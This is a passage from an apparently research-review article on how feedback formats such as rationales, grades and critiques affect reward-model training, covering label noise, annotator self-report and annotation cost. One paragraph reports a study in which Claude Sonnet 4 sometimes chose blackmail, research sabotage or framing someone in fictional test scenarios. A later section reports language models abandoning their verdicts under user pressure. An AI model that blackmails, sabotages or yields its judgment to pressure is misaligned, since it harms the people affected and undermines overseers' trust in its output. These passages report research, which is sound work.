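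The order of the text may partly explain the difference between the two studies. Ross and colleagues trained their models to give the answer before the reason, so the reason couldn't influence the answer. Model size probably matters too. Both studies found that larger models benefited more, and the largest GPT-3 had more than 200 times as many parameters as any model Ross and colleagues used.

Results also varied with the kind of reason. Explaining why the right answer was right raised accuracy on hard commonsense questions by 2.2 points. Explaining why the other answers were wrong lowered it by 3.7 points, and giving both explanations lowered it by 1.7. These differences are small compared with their margins of error, but they are relevant because a rationale for a preference often praises one response and criticises the other.

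Nobody seems to have run the equivalent experiment on reward models for language, which would mean planting length or layout in the preference data, then training with and without reasons. The closest evidence is that RIGHTDIFF scored higher on RM-Bench, the test for style bias, when training rewarded reasons as well as verdicts. But RIGHTDIFF's instructions already ruled out most reasons based on length and layout, so the result doesn't show that ordinary human reasons would have the same effect.

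*Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) adds irrelevant features, such as a date, to 10% or 90% of the training data and then tests models on data that differ from the training data. Researchers could adapt this design to reward models by making the better response the longer one in 90% of training pairs and the shorter one in every test pair.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic studied a related question, whether showing a model why an action is right generalises better than showing only the action. They tested Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional scenarios that tempted it to commit blackmail, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime, and it misbehaved 22% of the time. Training on about 10,000 examples of good behaviour in similar scenarios reduced this to 15%, while training on examples that also discussed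 the ethical reasons reduced it to about 3%. The results were similar with equal numbers of examples, which rules out the amount of data as the explanation. However, the model was trained to imitate examples rather than on preferences, and the instructions used to elicit the ethical reasoning may have changed other things about the responses.

### From "larger" to "safer"

Size is easy to name and measure, but annotators of language model responses often give reasons such as "it is safer" without explaining what counts as safe. In the ibuprofen example, response B warns about an interaction, recommends seeing a doctor and doesn't suggest a dose. "B is safer" rules out friendliness as the reason for the choice, but it could refer to any of the three. If most answers that annotators call safer recommend seeing a doctor, a method like ReCouPLe could learn that "safer" means recommending a doctor.

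A more specific reason, such as "it warns about the blood-pressure tablets", would settle the question for this pair. But it wouldn't show what a safe answer about a different drug looks like. A reward model would still need varied examples of safe answers, including some that don't mention a doctor and some that recommend a dose.

Annotators may also disagree about what is safe. One might think refusing to discuss doses is safer, while another might think refusing is more dangerous because the user could take too much. If both write "it is safer" about opposite choices, giving their reasons the same direction would combine two incompatible standards.

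The colour-swapped test was possible because everyone could agree which cube was larger. To build the same test for safety, researchers would first have to agree on which answers are safe, including in the difficult cases where they most need the reward model.

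## Annotator mistakes and unreliable reasons

Even annotators who agree on what makes an answer safe sometimes record the wrong choice, or explain a good choice with a reason that had little to do with why they made it. Richer feedback makes some of these errors easier to catch and others more harmful.

### Four kinds of error

A slip happens when an annotator means to choose B but clicks A, or skims B and misses its warning about the blood-pressure tablets. Careful annotators can also face a near-tie, where the responses are about equally good and the choice between them is random. People use scales differently too, so one annotator's "much better" may be another's "slightly better" even if they agree about both responses. An annotator may also give a reason that didn't affect their choice. Someone who liked response A for its friendly tone might write that it is "more thorough" because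 that sounds more respectable.

| Error | Comparison | Grade | Critique | Rationale |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slip | Reversed label | Reversed label, with extra weight if the grade is high | Little effect if the annotator read the response properly | May contradict the label, which exposes the slip |
| Near-tie | A coin flip that looks like a win | "Slightly better" marks the pair as close | The faults may still be real | A trivial difference may look decisive |
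| Different use of the scale | No effect | Wrong strength | Harsher or milder wording for the same fault | Harsher or milder wording for the same difference |
| Reason that didn't move the choice | No effect | No effect | The fault may be real but unimportant to the annotator | Credit goes to the wrong quality |

Critiques can also simply be wrong, and in Ye and colleagues' tests a poor critique was sometimes worse for a reward model than none.

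### What wrong labels do to a reward model

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) measured the damage from wrong labels by swapping the winner and loser in some of the 160,800 comparisons in an Anthropic dataset. Wu trained two reward models on the altered dataset, DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and Gemma (2 billion), and tested both on 8,552 pairs with their original labels.

Swapping 16% of the labels halved the average gap between DeBERTa's scores for the better and the worse response, and swapping 33% halved Gemma's. Accuracy fell much more slowly than the gap. The table shows DeBERTa's results.

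| Labels swapped | Accuracy lost | Pairs on which the model's choice changed | Correlation of score with length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | – | 0.16 |
| 10% | 0.9 points | 11% | 0.22 |
| 30% | 4.5 points | 20% | 0.29 |
| 50% | 17.4 points | 44% | 0.15 |

With 10% of labels swapped, the model's choice changed on 11% of pairs, but nearly half of those changes made it match the human label, so accuracy hardly moved. Some of the changes were probably not caused by the swaps, since two models trained on identical data from different random starts also disagree on some pairs.

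Wu treats the shrinking gap as hidden damage, which developers miss because they watch accuracy. But the Bradley–Terry model predicts smaller gaps even if the reward model learns everything it can. If people prefer A with probability p, and a random share s of the labels is swapped, A wins with probability

p − s × (2p − 1).

When p is 95%, the correct score gap is 2.94. With 16% of labels swapped, A wins about 81% of the time, and the correct gap is 1.42, about half as large. As long as random swaps affect fewer than half the labels, the better response still wins most comparisons, so with unlimited data the reward model would still rank every pair correctly. Gemma's gap shrank less than the formula predicts. With 33% of labels swapped, no pair should have kept more than about 35% of its original gap, so Gemma was probably overconfident.

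A better test of damage is whether a reward model still picks good answers. Wu had a small language model write 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, took each reward model's top-rated answer to each prompt, and scored these picks with a reward model trained on the original labels. With no labels swapped, the picks scored 0.335 higher than random answers. This advantage shrank as the share of swapped labels grew, and disappeared at 50%. The scoring model is only a stand-in for people, so its scores don't measure how much worse people would find the answers.

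Wu also found that for every reward model, however corrupted, the top-scoring answers had higher scores when they were selected from a larger set. This would be expected even if the scores were random, because the highest of 64 numbers is usually higher than the highest of 8. So a developer can't take a rising reward as evidence that the answers are improving.

Swapped labels also made DeBERTa rely more on length. The correlation between length and score rose from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.29 with 30% swapped. At 50% it fell back to 0.15 because the scores had bunched together, but the rank correlation, which ignores the size of the scores, was 0.39. Labels that are 50% swapped are pure noise and favour neither long nor short answers, so the preference for length at that level must have come from the model itself. Random mistakes can therefore add to the problem of surface features, because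 a reward model may rely on whatever is easiest to detect when the labels contain less information about quality.

The effect of wrong labels depends on which pairs are mislabeled as well as how many. Wu swapped the labels on either the 30% of pairs with the widest score gaps or the 30% with the narrowest. Swapping the widest-gap pairs left the average gap largely intact, while swapping the narrowest-gap pairs nearly eliminated it. DeBERTa's choice changed on 23% of test pairs after the widest-gap swap and on 40% after the narrowest-gap swap. The 40% result is almost as bad as that from swapping half of all labels at random.

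This is surprising because a reversed label on a clear pair has a larger gradient than one on a close pair. Wu's explanation is that reward models learn much of what they learn from close pairs. The experiment also exaggerates the harm from near-ties. If annotators choose at random on near-ties, about half the labels will be right, and the errors will partly cancel. Wu instead reversed every label among the closest pairs, which consistently trains the model toward the wrong preference.

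The dataset already contained errors before Wu's swaps added more. Anthropic's researchers agreed with its annotators only about 63% of the time, and Wu estimates that 10–15% of the original labels were wrong. Statistical tests can detect extra swaps at rates as low as 10%, but they require either several reward models or one known to have been trained on clean data, and developers rarely have either.

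### Do grades mark close pairs or add noise?

If errors are concentrated in close pairs, grades could help by giving those pairs less weight. Suppose 40% of pairs are close and 45% of their labels are wrong, while the other 60% are clear and 5% of their labels are wrong. If every pair has equal weight, wrong labels make up 21% of the total. If annotators mark the clear pairs "much better" and training gives those pairs three times the weight, as NVIDIA's training did, wrong labels make up only 12% of the total weight.

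Grades still help when annotators use the scale differently. If half of them never go beyond "slightly better", wrong labels make up 15% of the weight, which is still less than without grades.

Weighting labels by grade does harm when the least reliable annotators give the strongest grades. For example, careful annotators might be wrong 10% of the time and always write "slightly better", while careless ones are wrong 30% of the time and always write "much better". If both groups provide the same number of labels and "much better" counts three times as much as "slightly better", weighting by grade raises the share of weight on wrong labels from 20% to 25%.

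How noisy rating scales are depends partly on how consistent each person is. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for people who had rated the same thing more than once in PRISM, a dataset of chatbot conversations with ratings out of 100. One person rated an identical reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model as 87 one time and 54 another.

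These are some of the worst cases, because the researchers chose them for being inconsistent. Across all pairs of near-identical items that the same person rated in PRISM, the two ratings differed by 15 points or more 20% of the time. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful prompts are, Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of prompts that they considered equivalent. An annotator's two ratings for a pair were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One annotator gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a very similar request in more technical language.

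The errors also don't simply average out. In PluriHarms, the more consistent annotators rated prompts an average of 13 points more harmful. Removing the least consistent annotators changed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. This doesn't show that the new verdicts were better, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would improve a reward model. The scale itself could also explain part of the link between consistency and higher ratings, since someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

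All these ratings are for single items. An annotator grading a comparison sees both responses together, so a generous mood should make both seem better without changing the difference between them. Comparison grades may therefore be steadier than ratings, though the PRISM and PluriHarms data can't be used to test this.

An older result seems to show that ratings and comparisons often conflict. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) had people rate single responses from 1 to 7 and, separately, had people compare the same responses in pairs. For 59% of 500 pairs, the ratings implied a different result from the comparison. With GPT-3.5 as the annotator, the rate was 58%.

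Most of these conflicts involved a tie, such as when two responses both got a 5 but someone comparing them picked a winner. The ratings and the comparison favoured opposite responses in only 14% of pairs. People also disagree a lot when they use the same format. A fourth annotator who compared a pair that three others had judged agreed with the majority 62.7% of the time, counting half a point if only one side called a tie. Scored the same way, the ratings agreed with the comparisons 63.1% of the time. So changing the format seems to have added little disagreement.

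Bansal and colleagues also found that the conflicts were more common when the two responses were close in quality. This supports using grades to mark close pairs, since their winners are the most likely to change if annotators compare the responses again.

The format people used to judge answers still affected which training method looked best. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons, and used each to pick the best of 64 answers. People then judged the picks against answers from an older OpenAI model. When they judged by comparison, the reward model trained on comparisons raised the win rate by 11.2 points and the one trained on ratings raised it by 5.3. When they judged by rating, the gains were 4.3 and 5 points, respectively. A developer who tests only with comparisons may therefore underestimate other feedback formats.

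### Would an annotator notice a wrong label?

Psychological research suggests that annotators may miss their own mistakes even when they take a second look at a choice to justify it. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) asked people to choose the more attractive of two faces and sometimes secretly handed them the other one. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and then explained why they had "chosen" a face they had rejected, an effect the researchers called choice blindness. According to the British Psychological Society, these explanations were similar to those for real choices in emotion, detail and confidence.

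Wu repeated the experiment with AI responses. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs. For four of the pairs, the next page showed the response they had rejected under a heading that said they had selected it, and they had to explain the choice. In 182 of these 200 swapped trials (91%), they didn't mention that anything was wrong. Thirty-nine people missed all four swaps.

In one trial, a participant compared two answers about why Lucifer is known as the morning star and chose the one that explained the link with the planet Venus. The next page showed the other answer, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

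That kind of response was not typical, however. The table shows what people wrote across all 200 trials.

| What the explanation described | Trials | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The swap itself | 18 | 9% |
| The response the person had really chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| The response the person had rejected | 42 | 21% |
| Nothing specific, such as "Good response. I like it" | 71 | 35.5% |

When people missed the swap but gave specific explanations, 62% of those explanations fitted the response they had actually chosen, even though it was no longer on the screen. Many of these people therefore remembered why they had made their choice.

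Wu's participants made their choices normally, and a real annotation system would have recorded those choices correctly, so the 91% is not an error rate for preference data. The study is more informative about slips. An annotator who clicks the wrong response and then has to justify it may well not notice. A reviewer who compared the explanation with both responses could in principle have caught the 18 open objections and the 69 explanations that described the other response, which together make up 43.5% of the wrong labels. The annotator's own check would have caught 9%. The 42 explanations that fitted the response the participant had rejected would have made a wrong label look more trustworthy.

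Several features of the study make mistakes easier to miss than they would be in practice. The page for writing explanations showed only one response, whereas professional annotation tools often keep both on the screen. The participants probably didn't care much about many of the pairs, since they agreed with the dataset's labels only 56% of the time. Some may also have noticed the swap and kept quiet. 40% showed some awareness of the swaps when their answers to a later questionnaire are included. Language models sorted the explanations into categories, though people checked how the models classified what each explanation described.

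Replacing people with language models doesn't remove the problem completely. Wu had 15 models compare 200 pairs and explain their choices, then calmly told each model that it had preferred the other response. Nine models accepted this false statement at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4% and 33% of the time. When the models gave their choices without explanations, four of the 15 accepted significantly more of the false statements. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models still caught nearly all of the false statements.

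Disagreement had a much larger effect. In another test, Wu correctly stated the model's choice but said that the other response was much better and asked it to reconsider. Across the 13 models with valid results, the median model changed its choice 91.4% of the time. Recording only a model's first verdict would avoid this pressure, but a developer who discusses the verdicts with the model could end up collecting their own opinions. All 15 models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may behave differently.

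### Asking for evidence can improve the label

The best evidence that reasons make annotators more accurate comes from research on search engines. In *Why Is That Relevant?*, McDonnell, Lease and colleagues (2016) paid online workers to judge whether web pages were relevant to a search. Some workers gave only a judgment, while others also had to copy two or three sentences from the page to support it. *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing* (Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues, 2020) analysed the same experiment in more detail. The experiment covered 700 pages, with five judgments of each page for every version of the task.

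The table shows how often the workers agreed with expert judgments about whether a page was relevant.

| Task | One judgment | Five judgments combined |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judge the page | 65% | 86% |
| Judge the page and copy an extract | 80% | 92% |
| Same, then a second worker reviews the judgment | 85% | 96% |

The five-judgment figure in the last row combines one judge with four reviewers. In the second row, nobody used the extracts, so the entire 15-point gain for one judgment came from asking workers to provide them. Workers who had done at least 20 tasks took 29 seconds with an extract and 27 without.

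Having to find evidence may have made people read more carefully. It also makes cheating less worthwhile, since finding a believable extract for a random answer takes about as much effort as doing the task. Careless workers may also have seen the extra work and left, because both tasks paid the same. Kutlu and colleagues found that experienced workers did a similar share of the work in both tasks, and that both experienced and inexperienced workers were more accurate with extracts. That makes experience an unlikely explanation, but experience is not a reliable sign of care, so careless workers may still have left. A developer buying labels would get more accurate ones in either case.

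The extracts also helped other people check the work. Reviewers corrected 82% of the first worker's errors and introduced none. In one search for dogs to adopt, the first worker marked a page as definitely not relevant but copied a passage about dogs that needed new homes. The reviewer noticed the contradiction, which a comparison alone would have hidden, and corrected the label.

Automatic checks have worked less consistently. Kutlu and colleagues discarded judgments whose extracts shared little text with other workers' extracts, which raised the accuracy of five combined judgments from 92% to 96%. But in *Crowd vs. Expert* (Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues, 2018), a larger follow-up with about 25,000 judgments, the same kind of filter reduced accuracy. An unusual extract may come from a careless worker or from the only worker who read to the end of the page.

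Extracts are also poor evidence that something is missing. A worker can show that a page is relevant by copying the relevant part, but no passage can show that the rest of the page is irrelevant, and some workers just wrote "N/A". In the ibuprofen example, an annotator could likewise copy response B's warning but not the one response A leaves out. The annotator could name the omission in a written reason, and a reviewer could then search response A for the warning.

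Written reasons are easier to fake, though. In CoS-E, a dataset of explanations for answers to commonsense questions, *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales* (2022) found the same misspelt sentence about rivers and valleys in 119 of 1,221 items, and it seemed valid for only one of them. More than a third of the explanations in Wu's study were too vague to match to either response. A program can reject exact repeats, but a person or a language model would have to check whether a reason like "gives sufficient information" is true.

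### When the stated reason isn't the cause

An extract can be good evidence about a page even if the worker doesn't know what prompted their judgment. Someone who writes "I chose B because it warns about the tablets" is also making a claim about their own mind, which is harder to check.

Wu cites an experiment that the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977. They asked people to choose between four identical pairs of stockings. People preferred the pair on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned position as a reason. Instead, they talked about differences in quality that didn't exist. Annotation closely resembles this experiment, since the two responses also appear in some order on the screen.

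In another of Nisbett and Wilson's experiments, students watched an interview with a teacher who was either warm or cold, then rated his accent, appearance and mannerisms. Those who saw the cold version liked these less, although they were the same in both. Yet these students said his accent and mannerisms had made them dislike him, which reversed cause and effect. An annotator who dislikes a curt answer might similarly come to find it inaccurate, then sincerely give inaccuracy as the reason for disliking it.

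Nisbett and Wilson suggested that people often pick a reason that sounds plausible instead of looking inward for one. In several experiments, people who had only read a description of the situation named the same causes as people who had been through it, and both groups were wrong.

The experiments show that people can be badly wrong about their reasons, especially when the real cause seems irrelevant, but they don't show that most reasons are false. Some participants may have known that position affected them but felt silly saying so, and critics who reanalysed a related study found that its participants did have some knowledge of what influenced them. A missing warning about a dangerous interaction is also a much more obvious influence than the position of a pair of stockings.

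Giving reasons may even make the choice worse. In 1991 Wilson and Jonathan Schooler found that students who analysed why they liked or disliked several jams gave ratings further from experts' than students who only tasted them. Analysis may draw attention to qualities that are easy to put into words. The opposite seems to have happened with web pages, perhaps because the evidence that a page is relevant is in the text, while the taste of jam is hard to describe. If so, asking for reasons should help annotators judge facts and omissions, but could harm their judgment of a poem's rhythm or whether a joke is funny.

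Annotators may sometimes have no real reason for their ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that people often answer because the task requires an answer, or form a preference on the spot from whatever stands out. They classified 25 of the 44 most clear-cut inconsistencies in PRISM as cases with no underlying preference, including the three ratings of the same greeting. They judged this themselves from the content and the scores, so the exact share doesn't mean much. But someone who rates a greeting 10 one day and 100 another could probably write a sensible justification each time.

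A false account of the annotator's motives isn't always a problem for training a reward model. Suppose an annotator chooses response B because it is short, then writes that it warns about the tablets. The warning wasn't the reason for the choice, but it is in the response, and a good reward model should notice it. A method that rewards a model for finding the same faults as people would benefit from the annotator's comment. A false account is a problem when the stated quality didn't matter or isn't there. It can also be hard to detect. If the annotator chose A for its tone but wrote "more thorough", and A really was more thorough, no reviewer could tell from that pair alone that tone had decided the choice.

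A developer could look for influences that annotators don't mention by comparing their written reasons with their choices over many pairs. If annotators say they care only about accuracy but reliably pick the friendlier of two equally accurate responses, tone must also influence them. The developer could measure such influences more directly by changing only the tone of a response, or only its position on the screen.

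### Learning when some reasons are wrong

A training method can tolerate some wrong reasons if it doesn't treat each one as certain. Suppose an annotator's real standard is accuracy, but they cite accuracy only 70% of the time and length otherwise. If they give 20 independent reasons, the chance that most of them cite accuracy is about 95%. But a method that abandoned accuracy the first time the annotator cited length would almost certainly fail, because the chance that all 20 reasons are right is less than 1 in 1,000. The stricter version of ReCouPLe, a method that uses reasons, is closer to the second approach, and Hwang and colleagues tested it on cube tasks with error-free reasons.

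Sanjoy Dasgupta and Sivan Sabato formalized this idea in *Robust Learning from Discriminative Feature Feedback* (2020). A learner labels one item at a time and justifies each label by pointing to a similar earlier item. If the label is wrong, the annotator corrects it and names a feature that separates the two items. For example, the learner might call an answer safe because it resembles an earlier safe one, and the annotator might reply that the new one ignores the user's medication. When the feedback is always right, the number of mistakes the learner makes has a limit that doesn't depend on how many features the items have, which is useful when there are thousands of features and most are irrelevant. Dasgupta and Sabato proved that an algorithm can keep this advantage when some of the feedback is wrong, though the annotator's errors cause the learner to make extra mistakes.

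The result doesn't carry over directly to reward models, because it concerns labels such as "safe" and "unsafe" rather than preferences. It also concerns features that an item either has or lacks, while an annotator's reason, such as "more thorough", is much vaguer.

The 20-reason example also assumes that the errors are independent. They may not be, because Nisbett and Wilson found that people tended to make the same mistakes about what had influenced them. If most annotators prefer friendly answers but cite accuracy, collecting more reasons will only make a reward model more confident that accuracy decided their choices. A second annotator's reason adds little if both people are guessing based on the same idea of what a good reason sounds like.

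## How much each format teaches for its cost

Training with written reasons can take fewer examples but still cost more, because people need time to write them. A format's "sample efficiency" therefore depends on whether it means how much a model learns per labelled pair, per minute of an annotator's time, or per dollar, including the cost of computation.

Suppose a reward model needs 9,000 plain comparisons to reach a certain accuracy, but only 3,000 if each comes with a reason. (Just and colleagues found a saving of this size with model-written rationales.) Suppose also that writing a reason takes 90 seconds, and that choosing the better response takes 30 seconds if the responses are short and 4 minutes if they are long.

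| Responses | Format | Pairs | Time per pair | Total time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short | Comparison | 9,000 | 0.5 minutes | 75 hours |
| Short | Comparison and reason | 3,000 | 2 minutes | 100 hours |
| Long | Comparison | 9,000 | 4 minutes | 600 hours |
| Long | Comparison and reason | 3,000 | 5.5 minutes | 275 hours |

Reasons need a third as many pairs in both cases, but they save time only when the responses are long. If choosing takes c minutes and writing takes w, reasons save time when they cut the number of pairs by a factor of more than

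1 + w / c.

That factor is 4 for the short responses and about 1.4 for the long ones.

Computing costs can change the result again. At $30 an hour, reasons save $9,750 in wages on the long responses. But suppose the reward model writes 300 tokens before each score, and the developer needs 40 million scores over several training runs. At $1 per million tokens, the writing costs $12,000, more than the wages saved. A reward model that outputs only a score avoids nearly all of this cost. In NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 study, Wang and colleagues estimate that such a score takes about as much computation as generating one token, compared with hundreds of tokens for a model that writes a justification first.

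### What annotators' time goes on

Some additions to a comparison seem to take little extra time, judging by the few times measured in earlier sections. Annotators who gave a willingness to pay took 6–10% longer, and experienced workers who copied an extract from a web page took only two seconds longer than those who didn't, though neither group had to write a reason.

HelpSteer3 allows a rough estimate of the time that written reasons add. According to Wang and colleagues, the average conversation before the final responses has 2,638 characters and the average response has 1,695, so an annotator comparing two responses reads about 1,000 words. At 240 words a minute, that takes about 4 minutes. The reason for the preference must be 10 to 50 words long, which adds between 30 seconds and two and a half minutes if people compose 20 words a minute. Collecting reasons would then save time if it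 cut the number of pairs needed by a factor of more than about 1.1 to 1.6, depending on the length of the reasons. Annotators may also search the web to check facts, which makes the choice slower and the reason a smaller share of the total time.

Critiques take much longer to write. Under the guidelines, annotators write 50 to 250 words on the helpfulness of each response, which takes 5 to 25 minutes per pair at the same writing speed. Two full critiques would have to replace roughly two to seven plain comparisons to save time.

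Pay per minute also varies. Scale AI, which supplied most of the annotators, sets pay according to the project, the required skills and the local cost of living. If a pharmacist costs three times as much per minute as a general annotator, each minute of the pharmacist's writing also costs three times as much. But a pharmacist who has already spotted the missing warning about blood-pressure tablets can report it in a few words.

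### Why bits are a poor measure of teaching

A binary comparison can contain at most 1 bit of information, and an answer on a seven-point scale at most about 2.8 bits. A 20-word reason can contain up to about 266 bits if each word could be any of 10,000 words.

Most of those bits would teach a reward model nothing about quality. "B warns about the tablets" and "B mentions the interaction" differ in several words but make the same point, and a string of random words contains more information in this sense than either. A better measure is mutual information, which is how much the feedback reduces uncertainty about something the model needs to know:

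I(Y; X) = H(Y) − H(Y | X).

Here Y is what we want to predict, X is the feedback, and H is uncertainty in bits. The result depends on the choice of Y. If the label already gives the winner, the sentence about the tablets may add no information about which response won, but it may add a lot about how to answer the next question from someone who takes medicine.

Grades have a similar problem. In the HelpSteer2 preference data, the final grades varied enough to contain at least 2.3 bits of information each. But Wang and colleagues measured the agreement between annotators' original grades at only 0.489, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some of the information in a grade is therefore about the annotator rather than the responses.

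### How much the words add in HelpSteer3

The 2026 survey *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* estimated mutual information for HelpSteer3. It trained a logistic regression, a simple classifier, to predict the majority preference, first from one annotator's choice alone, then with that annotator's grade added, and finally with the written reason added too, which a small language model had converted into 384 numbers. The drop in prediction error at each step was the estimate of how much information the new format added.

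As mentioned earlier, the choice supplied most of the information. Several features of the test made this result likely:

- The annotator's own vote is part of the majority. If three annotators all flipped coins, each one's choice would still match the majority 75% of the time and supply 0.19 bits.
- HelpSteer3 keeps only the three annotations that agree most, so a single choice predicts the majority better than it would in the raw data.
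- The choice came first and got the credit for everything it shares with the other formats. A grade of "B is much better" already includes the choice, and most reasons probably reveal it too. If the reason had come first, the choice might have added little.
- Logistic regression can make full use of a yes-or-no input, but it can easily miss part of what 384 numbers say about a sentence. The survey argues that using the same classifier throughout keeps the ranking of formats fair, but this weakness affects only the text.

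Reasons added 0.892 bits of information about the strength of a preference. This gain fell to about zero when the researchers shuffled the reasons among annotators, so it isn't a quirk of the classifier. But the gain was smaller when measured separately for each group of annotators, ranging from 0.716 bits for code to 0.861 for general questions. Some of the combined figure may come from wording that reveals which group wrote the reasons. The multilingual group, for example, chose "slightly better" more often than the others. A stricter test would also delete phrases in the reasons that state the grade.

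The survey also tested whether written feedback points towards better answers. It subtracted the numbers for the feedback on the rejected response from those for the feedback on the preferred one, and did the same for the responses themselves. The two differences pointed in only slightly similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.070, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. This similarity could reflect shared vocabulary, because feedback on an answer about kidneys is likely to mention kidneys.

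None of these tests measures how much feedback on one pair improves a model's judgment of *other* pairs, which is what a developer most needs to know. The survey's figures are at best indirect evidence of this.

### When words can replace thousands of attempts

*Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2026) studies how quickly a learner can improve from comments when it never sees a score. The learner tries an action, such as an answer to a question, and receives a comment. It considers many hypotheses about the task, such as "a good answer checks for interactions with the user's medicines". Each hypothesis implies a reward for every possible action. The learner also has a verifier, a function that penalizes hypotheses that conflict with a comment, and it can use these penalties to rule hypotheses out.

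Their measure of difficulty is called the transfer eluder dimension. It is based on whether the comments so far settle the reward of a new action. They leave it unsettled if there are two hypotheses, h and h′, such that

- h fits the comments that h′ would produce on the earlier actions, with a total excess penalty of at most ε², but
- h and h′ give the new action rewards that differ by more than ε.

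The dimension is the length of the longest sequence of actions in which every action is unsettled when the learner reaches it. (Strictly, the tolerance can be any value of at least ε, as long as it is the same throughout the sequence.) If comments are informative, the learner soon runs out of such actions, so the dimension is small.

The main example is a mathematics problem with L steps, each with S options, only one of which is right. The table shows how the dimension grows, up to a constant factor, and what the formula gives for 5 steps with 10 options each.

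| Feedback | Growth | 5 steps, 10 options |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whether the whole solution is right | S^L | 100,000 |
| Which step goes wrong first | S × L | 50 |
| How to correct the first wrong step | L | 5 |
| The full solution | constant | 1 |

A learner that is told only whether its whole answer is right or wrong may have to try every combination of steps, as with a combination lock. If it learns where the first mistake is, it can solve one step at a time. A correction saves it from trying the options for that step.

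Corrections have this exponential advantage over an all-or-nothing reward, but preference comparisons can be more informative than such a reward. Suppose annotators prefer whichever solution gets further before its first mistake, and can declare a tie. The learner could request comparisons between solutions that differ in a single step, and again work through the steps one at a time. With 10 options per step, it would need no more than about 50 comparisons. Corrections would still be about ten times faster in this example, but the exponential advantage would disappear. It would return if annotators looked only at the final answer, because nearly every pair would be a tie between two wrong solutions.

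Formats further down the table also take annotators more work. Someone with an answer key can mark a solution wrong in seconds, but they have to read the solution to find the first mistake, and they have to know the right step to correct that mistake. The theory measures feedback only in rounds, so it doesn't account for this extra work.

Xu and colleagues also prove that, by their measure, learning from comments is no harder than learning from rewards if the comments always let the verifier distinguish hypotheses that imply different rewards. Their algorithm, HELiX, keeps every hypothesis that fits the comments so far. If one action is best under all of them, it takes that action, and otherwise it tries the action with the highest reward under any remaining hypothesis. Over T rounds, its total shortfall from the best possible reward grows at most in proportion to T^(3/4) times the square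 root of the dimension, apart from some slower-growing factors, so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero.

These guarantees assume that the right hypothesis is among those the learner considers, that the learner knows what reward each hypothesis implies, and that it interprets the comments well enough for the right hypothesis to fit them best on average. The last assumption is the hardest for a language model to meet. The guarantees allow for occasional noise and small errors, but not for consistent misreading. Suppose an annotator writes "It ignores the tablets", and the model takes this as a request for more detail on ibuprofen tablets. The model would rule out the correct hypothesis, and more comments of the same kind would make it more confident in its mistake.

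The HELiX algorithm did better than ordinary step-by-step prompting in Battleship and Minesweeper, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the learner. Both methods received the same comments, so the result supports the algorithm but doesn't show whether comments teach more than rewards. The learner also kept the comments in its prompt and wasn't retrained, so a round in these games isn't equivalent to a labelled pair in a reward model's training set.

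### Tests of several formats on the same tasks

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) compared six feedback formats in ten simulated control tasks, such as running and driving. The formats were ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions and comparisons of descriptions. A program generated all the feedback from the true reward or from expert policies. For descriptions, it grouped similar moments and gave each group's average reward instead of text.

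With 10,000 labels per format, descriptions and comparisons of descriptions generally produced the best policies, though demonstrations did best in a swimming task. Other formats often matched or beat ordinary comparisons. Descriptions were also less sensitive to noise than ratings and comparisons.

Equal numbers of labels didn't mean equal effort. A comparison records only which of two clips is better, and each clip can last 50 steps. A description gives the average numerical reward across many examples of one kind of moment. A program can calculate that average instantly, but a person would struggle to put a number on a particular combination of joint angles and speeds. Metz and colleagues acknowledge that descriptions would be difficult to collect from people. Demonstrations and corrections came from trained expert policies, and a developer who already had such a policy might not need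 the feedback.

*Diverse AI Feedback For Large Language Model Alignment* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested three feedback formats on language models, using 30,000 prompts for question answering, dialogue and summarisation. GPT-3.5 provided all the feedback on answers by Vicuna-7B, a small open model. Depending on the format, it criticised an answer for Vicuna to rewrite, rewrote the answer itself, or picked the better of two answers. Yu and colleagues trained Vicuna on the results with DPO and, separately, with a reward model and reinforcement learning. The table shows GPT-4's average rating of the trained model's answers, from 1 to 5.

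| Feedback | DPO | Reward model and reinforcement learning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3.23 | 3.23 |
| Critiques | 3.68 | 3.58 |
| Rewrites | 3.60 | 3.62 |
| Comparisons | 3.78 | 3.83 |
| A random format for each prompt | 3.69 | 3.69 |
| All three formats for every prompt | 3.59 | 3.56 |
| A format chosen by uncertainty | 4.16 | 3.96 |

Comparisons were the best single format on average, though with DPO both critiques and rewrites did better on question answering. This test could reveal little about the value of critiques, because their text, including any explanation of why the original answer was worse, was never used in training. Yu and colleagues turned every kind of feedback into a comparison, with the rewritten answer as the winner over the original, and nobody checked that the rewrite was better.

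Using all three formats on every prompt produced three times as much feedback as comparisons alone, but worse results. If more data can make a model worse, the number of labels is a poor measure of how much a format teaches.

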